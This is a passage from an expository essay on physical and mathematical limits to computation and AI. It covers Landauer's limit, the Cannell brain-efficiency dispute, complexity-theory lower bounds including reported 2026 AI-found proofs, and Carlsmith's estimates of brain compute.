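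These figures describe arithmetic under good conditions, and a working data centre is less efficient. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules and 10^12 FLOP per token, or about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Changing what counts as an erasure can change the answer by more than ten orders of magnitude, compared with about one for changing the precision or operating conditions.

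Litowitz and colleagues are the extreme case, because they count erasures per token. Each choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most 16.6 bits, and they use 12 bits as a working figure. Twelve erasures require at least 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, so they conclude that current hardware uses 5 × 10^19 times the minimum. Spread over 10^12 FLOP, twelve erasures come to about 10^-11 erasures per FLOP.

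| What the author counts | Erasures | Distance from today's hardware to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit multiplication in a conventional circuit | 512 per FLOP | 4.8 orders of magnitude |
| An 8-bit operation, as Forethought estimates it | 10 per FLOP | 6.5 |
| A 16-bit operation, in Tkachenko's benchmark for digital machines | 16 per FLOP | About 7 |
| A finished token, in Litowitz and colleagues | 12 per token | Nearly 20 |
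| A network that settles slowly into its answer, in Tkachenko | None | No minimum |

The first three rows concern machines that erase bits in every operation. The count of twelve erasures per token would apply to a machine that computes reversibly and erases only the finished token. Both counts are defensible, but they describe different machines. Anyone who uses the figure of nearly 20 orders of magnitude to predict how far chips will improve assumes that engineers will solve reversible computing. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a different figure, nine orders of magnitude, and calls closing the gap a matter of engineering.

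### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

The longest public argument about conversion premises began with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky said in late 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits on efficiency. Cannell replied in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain was within about one order of magnitude of those limits.

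Both thought the answer mattered for how suddenly AI might overtake people. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, hardware could still improve a million-fold after matching it, and an AI that designed better chips might advance very fast. If the brain is close to the limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve.

Cannell's estimate rests on three premises about energy requirements, which he gives in electronvolts. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, and Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 0.02 eV.

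Cannell's first premise is that a reliable bit costs about 1 eV. A bit held with very little energy flips when surrounding molecules jostle it. By his figures, a bit held with 0.02 eV is wrong 49% of the time, which makes it useless, and at 0.1 eV it is wrong 1% of the time. Errors become rare enough for reliable computing only at around 1 eV, about fifty times Landauer's limit.

Cannell then assumes that synapses, the junctions between neurons, multiply in analogue form, representing a number by the amount of charge that flows. With N charged particles, this amount fluctuates at random by about the square root of N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes about 256 squared, or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. His critics estimate the resulting energy at about 6,000 eV per multiplication. He calculates that all the brain's synapses together need at least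 0.1 to 1 watt.

The last premise concerns wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that lose energy as they pass a bit along. At 0.1 to 1 eV per tile, sending one bit a millimetre takes about 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Real chips use about this much, which Cannell took as confirmation. Applied to the brain's wiring, the rule gives another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's total power budget at about 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

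#### The replies

In 2023, a reader writing as DaemonicSigil published *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which challenged all three premises. On reliability, DaemonicSigil distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy a machine loses when it erases the bit. Protecting a bit may well take 1 eV, but the machine can in principle recover nearly all of this and lose only 0.02 eV. DaemonicSigil points out that Frank, whose work Cannell cites for the higher figure, makes the same point later in the same paper.

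DaemonicSigil also sees no reason why a machine must multiply in analogue form just because a synapse does. A digital device that erases two 8-bit numbers needs to lose no more than 16 times 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV, which is almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's analogue figure of 6,000 eV. Cannell answered that this ignores the wiring and the many parts of any practical multiplier. He has a point, since 16 erasures is the count for an ideal device and a conventional circuit needs more like 512. But even 512 erasures, at Cannell's own figure of 1 eV each, lose less than a tenth of his analogue figure, not counting losses in the wiring.

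Moving a bit along a wire does not erase it. DaemonicSigil imagines a hard drive full of data drifting through space, which carries its bits any distance without using energy. Even the energy that set the drive moving can be recovered when it slows down.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, thought the tiles themselves were a mistake, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces his argument. Copying a bit onto a cell in an unknown state must dissipate energy because the four combinations in which the two cells can start (00, 01, 10 or 11) merge into two (00 or 11). Byrnes considers a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, on which the voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in far less time than that, so the voltage rises along its whole length at once. Neighbouring stretches therefore never hold different bits, and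 there are no combinations to merge.

Another reader, spxtr, tested the claim on a commercially available rigid coaxial cable. The manufacturer's figures imply that a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses more than 90% of its power as heat over 100 metres. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the remaining signal could still carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. This shows that Cannell's figure is not a law for wires in general, but the cable is more than two centimetres thick, so the result doesn't establish that the tiny wires on a chip could do as well. Spxtr attributes the 10 to 100 femtojoules of real chips to a range of engineering constraints.

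The prize's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came to think the tile model was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible.

#### What the two sides disagreed about

Cannell replied that he had only ever meant conventional computers, which lose all of a bit's energy when they erase it and send signals through lossy wires. He conceded that he sometimes forgot to say so. *Brain Efficiency* does state the restriction, referring to "non-exotic, irreversible computers".

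Neither side questioned Landauer's limit, which Cannell and DaemonicSigil both state. They disagreed about the numbers that come after the law.

| Cost | Cannell, for conventional machines | His critics, for any machine |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a reliable bit | About 1 eV | About 0.02 eV |
| An 8-bit multiplication | About 6,000 eV | Less than 0.32 eV |
| Sending a bit along a nanometre of wire | 0.1 to 1 eV | No minimum |

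These numbers account for the whole gap between Cannell and Yudkowsky. If each multiplication takes 0.32 eV instead of 6,000 eV, the minimum power for all the brain's synapses falls from 0.1–1 watt to 5–50 millionths of a watt. Ignoring the energy used by wires, a brain that uses 10 watts is 5.3 to 6.3 orders of magnitude above that minimum. Yudkowsky's estimate of six orders of magnitude and Cannell's estimate of one can both be right, because they are distances from different limits.

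Both columns also rest on an unstated figure for how much useful work a synapse does. A participant in the prize thread objected that a synapse could hardly be near the limit when each signal involves some 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that the precision involved requires many particles. He accepted that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it did only a single AND operation. Determining which description is correct requires neuroscience, not Landauer's limit.

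Cannell thought that restricting his argument to conventional machines did not weaken it. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI running on ordinary chips rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable almost overnight. He compared himself to someone calculating that a particular bomb test will not ignite the atmosphere, who need not prove that no future device ever could. This is a fair defence against that scenario. Critics replied that an AI slightly better than people could design new kinds of hardware or acquire more of the old kind. Byrnes remarked that a machine as able as a person could use a thousand times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. Cannell's figures may be roughly right for the machines he had in mind, but they establish no limit on what AI could eventually do.

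### Landauer's limit and the steps of reasoning

Some recent papers apply the limit directly to thought. They often start by dividing a machine's power by kT ln 2 and treating the result as the most information the machine can process, as *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) does. But the result is the most information the machine can erase, and a machine that computes reversibly can process more.

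Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, takes the idea further, to a limit on understanding. For an agent with power P, the paper sets

K ≤ P Δt / (kT ln 2),

where Δt is the duration of one mental step and K is the step's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Li concludes that any intelligent agent needs something like language, to break the world into pieces small enough to fit within the bound. The paper also concludes that people may never understand the reasoning of a superintelligence with a much larger power supply.

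Landauer's limit caps the number of bits an agent erases, so Li needs a postulate that equates erasures with complexity. The paper does label the inequality a postulate, but either quantity can be large when the other is tiny or zero. In a memory of a billion random bits, the instruction "set every bit to zero" takes one line to describe and erases a billion bits. Flipping the bits according to a fixed random pattern takes a billion bits to describe, because the program has to contain the pattern, but it erases nothing, because flipping the same bits again restores the memory.

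Even if we grant the postulate, the bound is too loose to explain anything about human thought. For a brain running on 20 watts, it is about 7 × 10^21 bits for a one-second step. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so a person could take in something 400 million times as complex every second without exceeding the bound. The bound can hardly explain why people need language, or why experts misjudged a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, Li's main example. Since it depends only on power, temperature and time, it would also be fifteen times higher for a 300-watt graphics card than for a person.

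Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence* (this is a different Li), put a price on each step of an inference. They define the derivation depth of a conclusion as the smallest number of steps that leads to it from the basic facts, and they state that deriving it takes at least

E = depth × kT ln 2.

The added postulate is their Assumption 3, that every inference step is irreversible and erases about one bit. They mention Bennett's work on reversible computing, but the assumption rules out computing of that kind.

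Ordinary logic shows why the assumption may fail. From "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the road is wet", a reasoner infers that the road is wet. If the machine writes this conclusion on a blank line and keeps both premises, it has erased nothing. It can even restore the blank line without dissipating energy, by running the step backwards. In their proof, Xu and Li refer to steps that "commit or erase" a bit, but committing a bit to blank memory has no minimum energy requirement. A machine must dissipate energy when it clears its memory for the next problem, and the amount depends on how much it stored.

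For machines that do erase at every step, the formula gives a valid lower bound on energy, but one far too low to be useful. Xu and Li apply their framework to a large language model whose answers take five inference steps on average. Five steps at kT ln 2 come to about 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, while such a model uses around a joule per token. Nearly all of that energy goes into the arithmetic the model does to carry out a step, and derivation depth does not count that arithmetic.

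*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) is more careful about what follows from Landauer's limit. It discusses how the physicist Max Planck came to abandon a classical rule that predicted an infinite value for a quantity known to be finite, and asks what would make a machine give up a failing rule in the same way. It argues that Landauer's limit sets the minimum heat a machine must release when it erases information, but that this is logically independent of any penalty the machine faces for continuing to believe something false. A computer can erase the same number of bits, and release the same heat, whether its answer is right or wrong.

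## What mathematics can prove about how much computation a task needs

Most authors take their requirement premise from brains or from existing AI systems. Computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many steps problems require, offers an alternative. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a *lower bound*, a number of steps that no method can go below, which can serve as a necessary budget.

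### Sorting

Someone has n numbered cards to put in order, but can learn about the numbers only by picking two cards and asking which is larger. The cards can start in n! different orders (n! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n). Each order calls for a different rearrangement, so the answers have to tell all of them apart. Each answer has two possible values, so k comparisons distinguish at most 2^k orders. It follows that

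2^k ≥ n!, and so k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n.

Suppose we sort cards by comparing two at a time. Five cards can start in 120 orders, and six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 of them, so any method will sometimes need at least seven. By the same reasoning, any method will sometimes need at least about 18.5 million comparisons to sort a million cards. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small groups and then merges them, never needs more than 19 million.

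The proof holds for a clerk as much as for a supercomputer, because it assumes nothing about brains, chips or software. But it assumes that the sorter can order the cards only by comparing them. If the cards carry people's ages, from 0 to 120, a clerk can drop each card on one of 121 piles and then stack the piles in order, without comparing any two cards. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, gives specialised sorting of this kind as one of many ways around a lower bound. Every lower bound assumes some list of permitted steps, so a bound on all possible computers would need a list that includes everything a computer can do.

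### Bounds for any computer

Boolean circuits come close to meeting that condition. They are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and an engineer could lay out any digital computation on inputs of a fixed size as such a network. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that almost every yes-or-no question about n bits needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with n. He did this by showing that there are far more questions than small circuits, but his proof does not identify any specific question that is hard.

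Until recently, for specific problems that people might want to solve, mathematicians had proved only that the number of gates needed grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. In November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got slightly further with the problem of deciding whether all n items on a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the model proved the number of gates must grow at least as fast as n times a power of log n. The proof was a step in a paper about something else, and two outside mathematicians, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, were the first to notice its significance. The exact power is still unknown, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), which also extends the computer-checked proof to Boolean circuits. If the power were one, a list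 of a billion items would need roughly 30 billion gates, and today's chips can do that much work on far less than a joule.

Mathematicians have proved more about arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers but cannot use their individual digits. One of the problems is multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks do most of their computation. The traditional method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. Bill Gasarch's blog post *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the history. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reached 2.3713. OpenAI's models lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026. Seven weeks later they proved that it can go no lower, because an arithmetic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

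For grids with 10,000 rows, the minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the traditional method. The method behind the exponent of 2.25 may not be an improvement at that size, because such methods often help only with enormous grids. Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has a comparable bound for Boolean circuits. The bound also applies only to computing the exact product of any two grids. A program that recognises faces can round its numbers or use a method that multiplies fewer grids.

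The other recent success concerns the permanent of a grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. A computer can find the determinant in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, within a few hours of each other, that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's lower bound grows as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. If c is one, a grid with 1,024 rows needs at least about three million operations, which is only three times the number of entries in the grid. The best known method takes about 2^1024 operations, and the true requirement could be almost anywhere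 between the two. Fortnow adds that the result does not carry over to Boolean circuits.

### P versus NP

Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the field's most famous question, whether the classes P and NP are the same. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose answers it can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of NP problems, including this one, are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

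Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off.

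A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no polynomial-time method solves every case of these problems. It would not give the number of operations needed to find 300 friends on Facebook, because the two classes describe how work grows as the input grows without limit. The restriction would also apply to people as much as to machines. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson remarks that robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than ours. A proof that P = NP might be just as uninformative in practice. If the fastest method took n^1000 steps, even an input of size ten would require 10^1000 steps, far too many for any computer to carry out.

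The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how far theory can be from practice. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a list of three-part conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with methods that beat this bound on large enough problems. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its method does not differ from trying every combination until the variables and conditions number 2^131071, whereas the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

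Many published lower bounds for other problems relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Mathematicians could prove so little outright that they derived bounds from assumptions most of them believed. Fortnow defended the practice in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) and judged that nobody was likely to disprove the stronger version soon. He points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that these bounds may still be true but have lost their support.

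Belief in P ≠ NP has a similar basis. Gasarch lists his reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): many people have looked for fast methods and failed, a single success would make every NP problem easy, and it is his opinion. These reasons are sensible, but an author who rests a requirement premise on P ≠ NP is partly extrapolating from past human failures, and AI systems have recently solved several problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

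### Typical cases and approximate answers

P ≠ NP would rule out only fast methods that give the right answer in every case, and most practical work doesn't need that. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, is as hard as any problem in NP, but according to Gwern, programs have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

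Some methods come with a proven limit on how far their answer can be from the best one. In the travelling salesman problem, if a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, in polynomial time. In 2020 researchers lowered the 1.5 by one part in 10^36.

Some problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Suppose we want to choose as few people as possible from a social network so that every pair of friends includes at least one of them. A simple method always finds a group at most twice as large as necessary. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's models have proved the unique games conjecture. It follows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a group at most 1.99 times as large as necessary. This limit too applies to the worst case,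 and a method might do much better on most real networks.

Mathematical proof is a good test of how much the worst case matters. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, recounted in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. Finding a formal proof of a given length is an NP problem, so P = NP would make it possible in polynomial time. But AI systems have begun to find important proofs without relying on P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He had not imagined that it would find the proofs themselves within five years. In OpenAI's release of October 2026, however, the models had solved fewer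 than 10% of the problems they were given. This mix of success and failure is compatible with P ≠ NP, which allows a method to succeed on many interesting cases and fail on the rest.

### Tasks with no formal statement

To prove a lower bound, a mathematician needs a set of possible inputs, a rule for deciding which outputs are correct, and a list of permitted steps. The task "Find a formal proof of this statement" supplies all three, but "Write a good proof" doesn't, because nobody has a rule for what makes a proof good. Zamir is confident that OpenAI's bound on comparing the items in a list is correct, but Faisal quotes him calling the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated".

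Running a company is even further from a formal problem. The inputs include phone calls, rumours and changes in the law. Shareholders, staff and customers disagree about what counts as success, and a manager who cannot do something can pay someone else to do it. A mathematician could isolate one part of the job, such as finding the shortest route for the delivery vans, and prove that it is hard. But a company whose routes are 1% too long can still be very profitable, so a bound on finding the shortest route does not apply to running the company.

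### An attempted proof about human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce such a system by learning from data under idealised conditions. They argued that if she cannot do this efficiently, nobody can in the real world.

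They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. Dr Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation s with what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of suitable ones in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If five of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time might be good enough. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so a proof that even meeting it is intractable would be impressive.

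The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each sample pairs a string of bits x with a single bit y. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide from the samples which case holds, and earlier work had shown that this is intractable.

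Suppose an efficient method for AI-by-Learning existed. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour. If a perfect program existed, the method would have a fair chance of finding one that beat a coin toss, and a test on new samples would reveal this. If none existed, whatever the method found would fail the test. Repeating the procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. That is impossible under an assumption close to P ≠ NP, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.

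Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D means different things in different parts of the argument. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The proof rules out an efficient method that learns from every such distribution. It does not rule out a method that learns human behaviour well but fails on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance. Computer scientists had already known since the 1980s that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples.

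Guerzhoy exposes a flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. He replaces situations and behaviours with the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, and every step goes through as before. The proof would therefore imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been learning to do so since 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a mid-grey is intractable. Guerzhoy includes this easier task in case someone suspects that ImageNet is intractable in some deeper sense.

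Van Rooij and colleagues stressed that they allow only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include much behavior that no person shows, such as responding to each situation with the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including one with unpredictable output. But human working memory is small, so people use pen and paper to carry out long algorithms. Learning becomes easier if the data include what they wrote down. Without it, the task may be impossible for the same uninteresting reason that nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

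Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this distribution is hard to learn. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to favour some patterns over others, which is why some networks learn from images so easily. The objection does not show that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Defenders of the theorem have since used it to argue that AI systems cannot stand in for human participants in psychology experiments, but that argument also depends on the unproven premise that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn. Even a repaired theorem would only describe how the work grows with n, while an argument from physical limits needs a specific number of operations to compare with the number physically available.

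### Gwern's case against complexity arguments

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes a looser argument, that AI cannot far surpass people because the problems that matter become so much harder as they grow. The writer Ramez Naam gives one version. He argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to reason that a designer with twice the team's ability can build a mind with √2, or about 1.4, times the team's intelligence, which is 70% of the designer's own. But by that reasoning the team, with an ability of one, could not have built an AI with an ability of two. Gwern adds that the AI could always match its own intelligence by copying itself.

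Gwern reconstructs the general argument as a chain of claims: most important tasks are in hard classes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, which brings it only slightly greater rewards and makes little difference in the long run. Gwern disputes every step. An agent can settle for typical cases and approximate answers, use faster hardware or more of it, or change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Small advantages can also matter a great deal in competition. For example, an investor who earns an extra 1% a year can become very rich.

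These objections are enough to defeat the general argument, but some of them go too far. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. But the 94% is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the share of games won. More importantly, the essay shows that complexity theory does not stop AI from far surpassing people, which is not evidence that AI will. Such evidence would have to show that enough computation is available for particular tasks, and Gwern's examples from racing, investing and chess do not show this.

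Gwern also claims that an agent with hardware several orders of magnitude faster can handle inputs several times larger. This is true if the work grows as n², where n is the input size. A million-fold speedup then allows inputs a thousand times larger. If the work grows as 2^n, the same speedup adds only about 20 to n, because 2^20 is about a million. The work of breaking a code by trying every key grows this way with the key's length, so a defender can offset a million-fold speedup by making the key 20 bits longer.

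## Estimates taken from the brain

The number of operations that most tasks need cannot be derived mathematically, so authors usually estimate it from the human brain. They use the brain to support three claims: that physics allows human thought on about 20 watts, that some number of FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match a person, and that no machine could match a person with less computation than a brain performs. A working brain proves the claim about power and gives some support to estimates of how much computation is enough, but it cannot show how much is necessary.

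### What 20 watts proves

Carlsmith found that most estimates of the brain's power use lie between 10 and 20 watts. At 20 watts, a brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, enough to boil five litres of water. The existence proof described earlier is that humans think on this much power, and it doesn't depend on an analogy.

The same reasoning applies to learning and to groups. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours from birth to the age of thirty, so it is physically possible for an object to go from knowing almost nothing to practising medicine on that much energy. The eight billion brains that do all of humanity's thinking use 160 billion watts in total, about 13% of what US power stations can generate.

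But the proof does not cover silicon or give a number of FLOP. Stiefel and Coggan accept that brains are this efficient and conclude that an efficient artificial mind may have to be made of organic molecules.

The proof also leaves open whether engineers could find the right software. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the energy a single brain uses in a lifetime does not include the energy used in that search. Even a small nervous system can be hard to copy. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had simulated the worm's behavior accurately across a wide range of conditions, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

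### Carlsmith's estimate of what is enough

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, and he consulted more than thirty experts. He relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.

Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across their synapses. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

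(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. Allowing 100 leaves room for more complicated effects and for learning. Carlsmith also needs to model each neuron's "decision" whether to fire. Common models of this use between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons gives the same range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

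The brain's energy supply limits how fast its neurons can fire on average. Several older estimates assumed rates of 100 spikes per second or more. In the 2016 blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg notes that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the brain consumes. This is a good use of an energy limit, because the limit applies to the brain itself and researchers have measured how much energy its signals use.

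The number of FLOP per spike is much less certain. Spikes are rare, so a model needs much more compute if it updates every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. Even at one FLOP per update, it needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

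Carlsmith gives this result little weight, partly because a smaller network might do as well. He also points out that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could perform for us. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, though nobody could use the hurricane as one. The researchers proposed a better test: teach a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. If the neuron could learn this, that would cast serious doubt on simple models of neurons.

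Other evidence suggests that the mechanistic range is too high. Neurons are noisy, and many carry the same information. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, so modelling every cell may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones, but he admits that neuroscientists understand very little about how the brain processes information. Better recordings alone might not solve this problem. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a 1970s computer chip, and could observe every part of it. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip worked.

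#### Scaling up from a part

The functional method takes the computation an existing program needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec applied it to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that each of its million output cells detects edges and motion ten times a second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations, which gives 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

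Two more recent neural networks predict the spikes that the retina's output cells send. Carlsmith roughly calculates that running them for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. On the same basis, he estimates that the whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Moravec left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Carlsmith doubts that these omissions explain the whole difference. He suspects that part of it arises because Moravec tried to reproduce the retina's task, while the networks predict its spikes.

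Carlsmith also tries the method on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The program EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, using 10^9 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, roughly the human rate, it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he has to guess what share of the visual cortex does similar work, and how much larger the program would have to be to see as well as a person in every respect. He compares the first guess to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. His guesses lead to totals between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he calls them very made-up.

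#### The result

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities express his confidence and are not measurements. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* reports published estimates ranging from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

These estimates differ so widely that any statement about power based on them is nearly meaningless. Nvidia's B200 chip achieves about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule on 8-bit numbers. At that efficiency, the lowest estimate needs about 6 watts and the highest about 2 trillion watts, more than all US power stations can generate. Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP per second needs about 200 watts.

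Even a correct FLOP/s estimate would leave out the memory a machine needs and its means of moving data. If the brain stores one byte at each synapse, it holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Carlsmith estimates that holding this much in memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, the chip he uses for comparison. Together they would draw roughly one to ten million watts. Performing 10^15 FLOP/s would take only ten V100s.

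### Landauer's limit as a ceiling

The mechanistic and functional methods both depend on details of the brain that nobody is sure of. Carlsmith's limit method tries to avoid them by treating the brain as a sealed box with a known power supply. The argument has five steps:

1. The brain uses at most 20 watts and releases its heat into blood and bone at 310 kelvin (37 °C).
2. By Landauer's limit, it can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
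3. The smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
4. One FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about such an operation, on average.
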